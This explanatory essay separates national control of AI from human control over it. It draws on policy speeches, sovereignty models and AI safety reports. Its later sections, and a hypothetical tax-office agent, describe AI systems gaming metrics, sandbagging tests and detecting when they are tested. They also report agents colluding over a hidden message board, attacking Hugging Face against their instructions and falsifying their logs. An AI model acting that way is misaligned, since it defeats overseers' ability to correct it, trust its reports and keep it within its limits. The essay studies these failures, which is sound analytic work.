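# National control of AI and human control over AI: why they are confused and how they differ

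## What are the two kinds of control?

National control of AI and human control over AI are separate aims. National control is a state's ability to build, run, regulate and keep access to AI without another state or a foreign firm being able to prevent it. Human control is people's ability to understand what an AI system is doing, correct it and stop it, whoever owns it. A government can have one without the other. For example, a ministry's staff may closely supervise an AI service rented from abroad, even though a foreign government could cut it off next month. A ministry that owns its system may still have no reliable way to tell when the system goes wrong.

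The remedies differ too. A country that lacks national control can buy chips, fund domestic developers or sign supply agreements with friendly states. These steps don't give it human control, which requires testing, monitoring, staff with the authority to halt a system, and research on technical problems that nobody has fully solved.

Both aims concern the same technology. An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer, and its weights are the numbers inside it that largely determine which output it gives. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on a vast number of examples while an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. Engineers choose the examples and how to score the outputs, but they do not write the resulting behaviour themselves. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose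 models at a given time. General-purpose models can write, translate, program and do much else. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files or operating a website, with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why most states buy AI from someone else.

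### The chain from the public to the AI system

Control over an AI system runs down a chain. The public authorises a state, the state directs a developer by law, contract or ownership, and the developer trains and supervises the system. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a tax office, is beside the developer in the chain but usually has fewer ways to change what the system does.

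Floridi's account of state legitimacy in *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2020) follows ordinary political theory. Individuals pool their sovereignty over themselves, through deliberation, negotiation and voting, into a popular sovereignty that gives the state its legitimacy. He finds the contest between states and companies uneven. States depend on companies for almost everything digital, because companies design, make and maintain the technology. Companies set the speed of digital change, but states can steer it by regulating, taxing and buying.

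In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the lower part of this chain in two. He used the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent, here meaning a representative) whose interests may differ from its own. John Danaher's summary of the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes two such problems. In the first, wealthy backers, perhaps governments, hire engineers to build a highly intelligent AI and must make sure the engineers serve the backers' interests. This may be difficult, but anyone who hires people faces the same difficulty. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is between the humans in the project and the AI they have built.

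A state that worries about a foreign supplier faces a version of the sponsor's problem across a border, since the engineers answer to a different company and that company answers to a different government. The state can still audit the supplier, sue it or switch to another, and these threats work because the supplier consists of people who care about money and courts. But a trained model's behaviour comes from its training, which can go wrong in ways that no contract can address. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Although nobody had cheated or disobeyed an instruction, the agent had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The two goals had produced the same behaviour on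 the training levels.

In later slides, Bostrom (2017) lists "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem" as separate ways to improve the odds of a good outcome. The slides include corrigibility, the design of systems that accept correction, among the technical research topics. Governance in his sense is broader than national control, but his distinction is much like the one between human control over AI and national control of AI.

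National control concerns who holds the upper positions in the chain of command over an AI system, while human control concerns whether the last link in that chain, between people and the system, works at all. Voters, ministers and chief executives can act on the system only through that last link, so if it fails, they all lose control, whatever their country.

### What governments mean by sovereignty

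AI sovereignty is the policy aim of national control over some or all of the inputs to AI. The phrase grew out of an older one, digital sovereignty, which Floridi treats as control of the digital in general: data, software, standards, hardware, services and infrastructure. One of his examples comes from June 2020, when the British government dropped its own design for a coronavirus contact-tracing app and accepted the approach that Apple and Google supported. An Apple executive had said that the two companies could disable the system region by region once it was no longer needed. France refused the companies' terms and built an independent app. The dispute was entirely about whether a health ministry should accept Apple or Google having the power to switch the system off, since nobody doubted that someone could do so.

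Scholars disagree about how much the term means. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, conclude that people now understand it more as a discursive practice, a way of talking in politics, than as a legal or organisational concept. They write that governments use it to convey that states should reassert their authority over the internet and protect citizens and businesses from threats to their self-determination. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, finds that most definitions include some idea of control, but argues that control alone is not enough for sovereignty. Sovereignty in the traditional sense is authority, or legitimate control, and legitimacy requires the consent of the people affected. He therefore calls the large technology companies only "quasi-sovereigns" over AI, because they have a great deal of control but a weak claim to legitimacy.

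In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) defines the term as domestic control over the data that train models, the computing power that runs them, the skilled people who refine them and the energy they consume. The strong form requires domestic control of all these inputs, while in the weak form trusted allies may control some of them. Frazier opposes the drift towards the strong form and observes that many nations have so far settled for the weak one by relying on American chips or Chinese open models.

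*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) leaves self-sufficiency out of its definition and describes a spectrum of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI. It argues that almost no country could own every layer of AI, because minerals, chips, networks and talent all have concentrated chokepoints, which are suppliers or inputs that so many depend on that whoever holds them can cut others off. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2026) draws a similar line between "harder" and "softer" notions of sovereignty. It warns that the softer kind can give false comfort, since foreign vendors keep their leverage. It also notes that companies use "AI sovereignty" for something more modest, such as running a model on their own premises.

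For most practical purposes the softer definitions are more useful, because a definition that nearly every country fails does not help anyone choose a policy. But both hard and soft definitions mostly measure where inputs come from and how freely a government can choose among them. A country could meet Frazier's strong standard, with its own data, chips, engineers and power stations, and still run a model that behaves in ways its engineers did not intend and cannot correct.

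### What it would mean to lose human control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. In their glossary, a loss of control scenario is one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The definition in the report's main text is slightly stricter, since regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

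The definition covers only systems that are outside anyone's control. If a foreign company can shut down the model that runs another country's ports, the country has a serious problem of national control, but the definition does not apply because somebody still controls the model. The report sets three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario: the systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities in that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. Rivalry between countries may well affect the third condition, through rushed deployment, but a model's country of origin does not determine whether any of the three is met.

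The report calls these scenarios active loss of control. It distinguishes them from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control weakens, even though no AI system resists them.

Experts dispute how likely the active kind is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time could not bring about such a scenario. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues wrote that capabilities and behaviours that undermine control had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and called them early warnings.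 A more sceptical review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), finds loss of control scenarios only weakly plausible but also supports continued monitoring.

These judgements are closer than they look. A model can spoil a safety test without being nearly able to escape everyone's control, and the case for human control does not depend on that catastrophe. The Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents lists interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles, and a bank using agents needs both in its everyday work.

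*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) fairly criticises writers on the subject for rarely saying what control is before they describe losing it. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This is broader than the safety report's definition because it covers control of outcomes as well as control of AI systems. By this definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of it. The paper's most useful point for the confusion between national and human control is that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a government may fully control its chip supply but have very little control over the software that runs on the chips.

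### Sovereignty definitions that include the power to correct

Some accounts of sovereignty include control over the AI model itself. Floridi defines control as the ability to influence something and its dynamics, including "the ability to check and correct for any deviation from such influence", and Roberts adopts the wording. Taken literally, this definition implies that a state that cannot correct its own model is not fully sovereign over it. Floridi adds that control comes in degrees and that its holders can pool or transfer it, so he does not treat ownership as the test of control.

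Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that a country can start with a sovereign model and lose control of it as updates, user feedback and outside services change how the model behaves. Sovereignty is therefore a continuing process that depends on a long-term capacity to audit and adapt models. They also ask who has the authority to override an AI system in a high-stakes decision, and they worry that India is building "sovereign inputs" without securing sovereign outcomes.

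Their formal model, however, shows how easily this part drops out. It scores a country's sovereignty as a weighted sum of four capacities, each between 0 and 1:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D stands for data, C for computing power, M for autonomy in models and N for alignment with local languages, values and norms. The weights w, which add up to 1, express a government's priorities. Each capacity rises with spending, at a diminishing rate. For data the formula is D = 1 − e^(−a·x), where x is the money spent and a is how productively the country turns money into capacity. The formula for model autonomy is similar but adds a bonus when data and computing power are both strong. No term falls when a model misbehaves or when an attempt to correct it fails. Even the norms term, which is the most closely related to the system's behaviour, depends only on spending. With enough money, a country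 could therefore bring S close to 1 while running a model that nobody could reliably correct.

So the two aims overlap in the more careful definitions of sovereignty, which include the power to correct AI systems as one element among several. That power is harder to buy or count than a data centre.

### One tax office in four situations

Putting the supplier's nationality on one axis and people's ability to correct the system on the other gives four cases.

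| | People can correct the system | People cannot reliably correct it |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic supplier** | National control and human control | National control only |
| **Foreign supplier** | Human control only, for as long as the service lasts | Neither |

Suppose a tax office uses an AI agent to read returns, ask for missing documents and handle disputed refunds. The office rates the agent by how many disputes it closes each month. After a few weeks, the agent starts sending long, intimidating letters to people the office owes money. Many of them give up, and the office counts their abandoned claims as closed. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the office rated the agent on a stand-in for what it wanted.

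Suppose first that the supplier is domestic, so no foreign ministry has a say, and that the agent can be corrected. An auditor reads a sample of letters and reports the problem. The office pauses the agent, the supplier's engineers change the scoring and retrain the agent, and the refunds go out.

If the supplier is foreign and the agent is correctable, the story begins the same way. The auditor spots the letters, the office pauses the agent, and a repaired version arrives from abroad within a week. Then a trade dispute breaks out and the supplier's government forbids the export of the service. The office goes back to paper in the middle of the filing season, even though the agent now works properly.

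In another case, the supplier is domestic, or even state-owned, but people cannot reliably correct the agent. When auditors run test cases, the agent writes polite letters because it can tell tests from real taxpayers. (Bengio and colleagues report that models regularly identify test prompts as tests.) When engineers penalise the agent for sending forbidding letters, it stops sending them and begins asking for documents that taxpayers cannot obtain. The minister can dismiss the head of the company, or shut the whole system down and suspend refunds across the country, but she cannot get the agent to do the job properly.

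In the last case, the supplier is foreign and can't explain the agent's behavior any better than the office can. The office has the same misbehaving agent, plus the risk that someone abroad will withdraw it or change the terms. If the minister replaces the supplier with a domestic firm that trains its agent in the same way, she removes that risk, but the new agent will keep sending the letters.

The table simplifies both axes. A supplier's nationality is only a rough proxy for national control: a domestic firm may depend on rented foreign chips, while an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can keep running in a country that its developer would like to cut off. Correctability comes in degrees. The axes are also related, since a foreign supplier that withholds its logs or weights makes correction harder for the office. Even the worst cell is not loss of control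 as the safety report defines it, because the minister can still shut the agent down. Loss of control would require an agent that could keep itself running despite her efforts to stop it, for example by copying itself to computers beyond her reach.

### Two tests

Two questions help sort a complaint about AI into one aim or the other. The first is whether the problem would remain if every foreign supplier became trustworthy, and the second is whether it would remain if every country had its own model.

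If every supplier were trustworthy, none would cut off the service, spy on the customer or change the terms under pressure from its home government. The tax office would have no filing-season crisis, and the British government would have little reason to mind who could disable a contact-tracing app. The problem of the forbidding letters would remain, because an honest company can sell in good faith a system that it cannot correct. Misleading test results would also remain a problem. Bengio and colleagues report that, in several experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment, and even a well-intentioned supplier would pass on the wrong score.

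The question about every country having its own model covers cases that the question about trust does not. Frazier notes that AI systems perform markedly worse in languages such as Arabic, Thai and Punjabi because English dominates the training data. Even a perfectly trustworthy foreign supplier might neglect Thai, but Thailand could improve performance in Thai if it had its own model and enough Thai text. Poor performance in Thai is therefore a matter of national capability, although nobody has lost the power to correct or stop an AI system.

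A problem that survives both questions is not one of national control, but it is not necessarily one of human control either. Criminals' use of a chatbot to write malicious software would survive both, yet the chatbot may be doing exactly what its users ask, under a developer who could switch it off. The October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, recommends analysing misuse separately from risks of control for this kind of reason. To be one of human control, a problem must also concern whether people can understand, correct or stop the system. Passive loss of control meets that condition even when no machine misbehaves. Officials who have stopped reading the files behind an agent's decisions are no better able to correct those decisions when the agent is their own country's.

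## How do governments come to speak of the two as one?

A leader's speech on AI has to reach chip makers, soldiers, foreign ministers and worried voters at once, and the word "control" appeals to all of them. Leaders can reasonably use the word for both national control of AI and human control over it, but they are wrong to offer progress on one as proof of progress on the other.

Suppose a minister opens a state-owned data centre and announces that the country's AI is now under human control. The building protects the country against a foreign cut-off, but people may still be unable to detect or correct errors in the models it houses. Ministers can also make the opposite mistake. A health minister may point out that a doctor approves every recommendation from a foreign diagnostic system, and conclude that the country controls its medical AI, even though the supplier could still withdraw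 the system.

A government confuses national control of AI with human control over it when it moves from one to the other without giving a reason for the link. A minister who announces a new data centre and funding for model testing in the same speech is pursuing both aims without confusing them. She can also link the two without confusion if she gives a reason that others can check, for instance that her auditors can now read logs that a foreign supplier used to withhold.

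### One Chinese word for both aims

The Chinese word *kekong* (可控) means "controllable". Xi Jinping used it in two ways at a study session on AI held by the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He calls on the country to master high-end chips and basic software, and to build a foundation for AI that is *zizhu kekong*, or "autonomously controllable". Three paragraphs later in the account, he asks for new laws, technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, so that AI will be safe, reliable and *kekong*.

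English readers can easily misread "autonomously controllable", because writers on AI usually call a machine autonomous when it acts by itself. In the Chinese phrase, *zizhu kekong*, the country is autonomous. *Zizhu* means deciding for oneself, and a chip is *zizhu kekong* when no foreigner can withhold it, which is a matter of national control. The later use is nearer to human control, although the readout does not specify who should have that control.

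Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes that controllability has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy but that its meaning varies widely. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on a later speech by Xi, she says it may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. A system can be controllable in one sense but not in another. For example, a chatbot that never strays from the party's line is politically controllable, even if its chips come from abroad and its engineers barely understand it.

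In China, the two meanings are confused partly because the party expects to hold every kind of control itself. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examine a nonbinding risk framework that two bodies under China's internet regulator published in September 2025. The framework says that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer interpret this as a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". They also note that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

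By the test above, the April readout contains no error, because Xi wants chips for one purpose and monitoring for another and doesn't claim that domestic chips make AI safe. The risk is that lower-level officials who have to apply the word *kekong* will confuse the two kinds of control. If a city's purchasing rules required only that AI be *kekong*, a buyer could satisfy them by checking where the chips came from, without anyone testing the model. The readout's wording does little to prevent this.

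### "Loss of control" in Xi's speeches

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is a less flexible word, and it did not appear in Xi's published speeches until 2026. On 30 January he addressed the Politburo on the industries of the future. In the official readout, he asks officials only to "guard against related risks"; the American think tank CSIS reproduces the text in Chinese and English in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026) announced that the fuller version would appear on 1 June in *Qiushi*, the party's flagship journal.

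In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) tells officials to prepare for new types of risk, such as technology running out of control (*jishu shikong*), the breakdown of ethical norms and the misuse of data. *Jishu shikong* covers much more than AI here, since the industries he has in mind include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces, as well as embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines). Earlier in the speech, Xi addresses national control. The English version, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), has him asking for "extraordinary measures" against "chokepoint" problems. The Chinese term, *kabozi*, refers to a grip on someone's neck. Xi treats dependence on foreigners and runaway technology as separate problems with separate remedies.

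Xi brought the two much closer together at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he added that governments must keep refining their measures to prevent loss of control. Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular.

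It is uncertain how much the phrase means. Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, but she doubts it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people intend. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks is some evidence of that concern, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model's design. But Arcesati reads an essay from the day before, in the party's main theory journal, as leaning towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. That idea is closer to passive loss of control, the gradual surrender of decisions to AI.

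Chinese diplomats had begun to use the idea some years before it reached the top of the Chinese state in July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American institute that campaigns for limits on AI development, quotes China's ambassador telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

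Chinese scholarship has no established definition of loss of control (*shikong*) in AI either, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Writers generally understand it as the opposite of control, so anything below the threshold for control counts as loss of control. Under this definition, *shikong* is as ambiguous as *kekong* (controllable). If control can mean domestic supply, an American ban on chip sales becomes a loss of control, and a ministry could spend money budgeted for that risk on a chip factory.

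Xi discusses the two side by side in his July speech. Directly after the words "always under human control", he urges countries to oppose overstretching the idea of national security in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He names no country, but American limits on chip exports are the obvious target. The step from one idea to the other is easy in Chinese because *anquan* means both safety and security. Xi uses the word in this paragraph both for AI that is "secure and controllable" and for national security. MIRI quotes the passage only as far as "under human control", so its readers see the safety pledge without the complaint that follows.

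Xi places the two demands side by side without deriving one from the other, so this is still not the error. But because he presents them together, a government that would gladly work with China on keeping AI correctable finds the offer tied to a trade dispute.

The speech also appeals to other countries' wish for national control. It offers developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, encourages open-source AI, and warns that AI must not damage the uniqueness of national cultures. Two other contributors to DigiChina's forum are sceptical. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a chance for Beijing to make the world depend on Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan, which is building its own language model to reduce its reliance on Chinese models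 and training data, in that effort.

### India's MANAV vision

India puts both aims under a single name. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented a "M.A.N.A.V. Vision" for AI. *Manav* is the Hindi word for "human", and the N stands for national sovereignty. A listener could easily conclude that India's sovereignty keeps AI under human control.

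The official summary of the speech, PMIndia's *Artificial Intelligence marks a transformative chapter in human history* (2026), makes a more modest claim. It gives each letter a principle and a short gloss:

| Letter | Principle | Gloss in the official summary |
|---|---|---|
| M | Moral and ethical systems | Ethical guidelines should underlie AI |
| A | Accountable governance | Rules should be open and oversight strong |
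| N | National sovereignty | Data stays with its "rightful owner" |
| A | Accessible and inclusive | No monopoly should hold AI, which should multiply what people can do |
| V | Valid and legitimate | AI should comply with the law and be open to checking |

The explanation of sovereignty is surprisingly narrow. It covers data but not chips, models or skilled people, and the "rightful owner" could be a citizen, a company or the state. A person in Pune benefits from keeping the rights to her medical records, but that does not make India less dependent on foreign AI. Oversight and verification, which do concern human control, come under other letters.

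Modi made his clearest statement on human control outside the acronym. He said AI should have "an open sky" while command stays in human hands, and compared it to GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the final decision to the user. The comparison fits a system that gives advice better than it fits an AI agent, which may have sent a payment or deleted a file before anyone reviews the decision.

GPS is also an example of human control without national control. The United States government runs the satellites, but a driver in Delhi still chooses every turn. Modi did not make the reverse error of arguing that the driver's freedom made India sovereign in navigation.

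Modi comes closest to confusing the two in the speech when he turns to industry. He praised three Indian companies for launching AI models and apps at the summit, and said that secure data centres, a strong IT backbone and a lively start-up scene make India a natural hub for "secure AI solutions". That claim is reasonable if "secure" means protected against intruders, but an audience might take it to mean that the models behave as intended, and data centres and start-ups are no evidence of that. When Modi speaks of safety directly, he argues that open code would let millions of young people make AI "better and safer". Whether openness has that effect is disputable, but the argument depends on how many people can inspect and improve a model, not on whether the model is Indian.

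MANAV, as the official summary reports it, therefore passes the test. But the acronym makes it easy to forget that there are two aims. An official who reports progress on "MANAV" could mean progress on data rights, on oversight or on both.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in Shenzhen

Xi also used the phrase "under human control" abroad, at a White House summit on 24 September 2026, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, while President Trump resisted curbs on AI. They disagreed in much the same way in Shenzhen in November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

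They did agree on weapons, at least by the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement on television on 20 November. His description narrowed as he spoke. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The last version would allow an AI system to pick individual targets on its own within an operation that a general has already approved, but the first would not.

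Involvement is also weaker than control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation she cannot check is involved in the decision, but she can do little to understand or correct it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how their understanding would work.

Bessent, however, distinguished the two aims more clearly than most. He said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that rivalry for AI supremacy would not affect it. In the same interview he defended tighter limits on China's access to chips, and called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems. He presented this, correctly, as a claim about national security. He would have confused the two aims only if he had added that America's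 lead keeps American models under human control. A lead over China may help to stop a Chinese cyberattack, but it is not evidence that an American model would obey an order to stop.

### Sovereign people and sovereign machines

Meanwhile, people have begun to use the word "sovereignty" for human control over AI as well. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an essay for *TIME*, Marshall (2026) warns that key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. Here the sovereign is humanity, and its rival is AI instead of a foreign power. A country could give up this kind of sovereignty to AI agents developed at home by letting them run its ministries.

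*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, applies the word "sovereign" to the AI systems themselves and describes such agents as something to prevent. A procurement official would naturally take "sovereign agent" to mean almost the opposite, an agent that runs on domestic servers under domestic law and is therefore something to buy.

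Neither title makes the mistake of treating a nation's independence as a sign that people are in charge of machines. Both probably borrow the word "sovereignty" for its political force. But anyone who searches government documents for that word to measure concern about human control will now find three different subjects, and will need to check each time who is supposed to be sovereign, and over whom.

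### What sovereignty debates leave out

None of these official texts argues outright that a self-reliant country has its AI under human control. The more common fault may be discussing national control without mentioning human control. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, finds that sovereignty debates rarely focus on shared catastrophic and large-scale threats. The memo came out of a workshop on the global demand for AI sovereignty, which Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held on 17 June 2026.

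The memo attributes the confusion mostly to priorities. In many middle powers and emerging economies, the debate starts from dependence on foreign suppliers, concentrated markets, subordination to larger states and what the memo calls extractivism, roughly the taking of a country's data, labour and resources for other people's profit. Cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents seem remote by comparison. The AI risks that people in poorer economies can readily picture are economic, such as the loss of informal jobs. Even when the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, which drew attention to dangerous capabilities, the alarm abroad was mainly about who controlled access.

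Europe fits this pattern in the memo's account. The memo lists the European Union among the places with the most sovereign AI projects, and traces the EU's regulatory and technology policies partly to the idea of a "third stack", a set of AI models and hardware that is neither American nor Chinese. Countries would agree on common standards for buying AI and pool their purchasing power. This is a plan for national control, or a shared European version of it. The purchasing standards could also serve human control if they required suppliers to hand over logs or provide a working way to halt the system, but a third stack could be built without such requirements. Because the memo describes the strategy without quoting European officials, it can't show whether any of them has confused the two aims.

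According to the memo, governments may come to give more weight to shared safety if powerful models spread widely and cause serious harm across borders, for example by disabling power or water systems. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of advanced models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and began to speak of it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is sincere or opportunistic.

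The workshop finding is limited evidence, because it rests on one day's discussion and the organisers' continuing research. The memo describes the participants as experts from civil society, industry and academia, who may know sovereignty debates well, but their impressions are not a count of what ministers say. The memo was also written to advise on how the United States should spread its technology, which directs attention to what foreign customers want and fear. Finally, the finding concerns catastrophic and large-scale risks, while human control also includes correcting everyday errors, which a sovereignty debate might well discuss as accountability.

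Still, the finding agrees with the speeches in one respect. Modi explains sovereignty in terms of data, and Xi's remarks on chokepoints concern supply. When these leaders ask for human control, they do so in separate sentences and give few details of how anyone would achieve it. The organisers also treat the connection as unsettled, and list how perceptions of AI risk influence national sovereignty strategies among their priorities for further research.

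## Does owning an AI model let a country control what it does?

A country that owns a model can run it, retrain it, record what it does and switch it off, but may still not know why the model acts as it does or whether training has produced the behaviour its engineers wanted. Hardly any state could own everything that goes into a frontier model. A few companies come much closer, and their troubles in 2026 are the best evidence of what an owner can and cannot do.

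Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control. Someone must be able to set goals and change them. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. That loop must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, if any part of the system has its own goals, they must fit the overall goal. A government can buy much of what it needs for the first three. The fourth is harder to meet because the model is a part with its own goals, and nobody writes those goals directly.

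### What each layer gives its owner

A country that owns its training data decides what the model learns from. It can add court rulings in Thai, remove private medical records and, if it finds a flaw, fix the data and train again. But it can't predict from the data exactly what the model will learn. The researchers in the coin experiment chose every training level, and their agent still learned to head for a place instead of a coin.

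A country with its own computing power can run its model without foreign permission, and weights are of little use without computing power. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey. They put the cost of a suitable national facility at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. At that rate, a ministry that needs 1,000 chips to run its agents would need about 200 more to monitor them. The owner of a data centre can also cut the power, although that stops only the copies running there.

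Engineers who have a model's weights can copy the model, keep an old version, train it further and attach detectors to its internal activity. The American company OpenAI now runs such detectors on every word or word fragment its most capable models produce in certain kinds of work. A detector can flag a suspicious pattern, but it doesn't explain the model's reasons. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and engineers can't simply read them to learn what the model is trying to do.

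According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most countries that build national models start from weights someone else trained, because adapting an open-weight model costs a few million dollars, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The new owner inherits whatever the original training put into those weights, usually without the records of that training.

A state's own operating staff answer to its ministers and can pause a system without asking a supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski think no form of AI sovereignty works without people who can test, adapt and run the systems. But a large group of AI agents produces far more text than any staff can read, so the staff come to depend on other AI systems for an account of what happened.

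A state can legally order a domestic developer to keep logs, open them to inspectors or shut a model down, but it can't make the developer supply knowledge that the developer lacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and scoring. The company also acknowledged how hard it would be to make such documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A parliament could make the documents compulsory now, but the evidence in them would still be weak.

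### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has the weights, training data and logs of its models, and it employs the people who trained them. Few states could know a national model as well as OpenAI knows its own. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had given to tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone and attack its target program through one specified weakness. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the targets could not be broken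 that way.

Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately.

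The test's instructions set clear limits, and the agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack broke them. They joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their "peers". So an owner can't assume that a model that understands a rule will follow it.

The case also shows that an owner's logs can be unreliable. Agents trying to fool the scorer found a way to make their records show actions they had not taken, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious attempts at this, none aimed at deceiving people, but could not rule out subtler ones.

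The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of this work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes, were often biased toward the agent whose transcript they were reading, and might also have been deceptive without anyone noticing. The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without them. A ministry investigating its own model would probably face the same choice with fewer experts.

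Nobody has publicly established why the models behaved this way. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain it. METR wants future investigations to examine whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether their planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

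### OpenAI's pauses and its failed shutdown

OpenAI owned its models, so it did not need anyone's permission to act. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the July break-in had also reached four other, unnamed services.) The company isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

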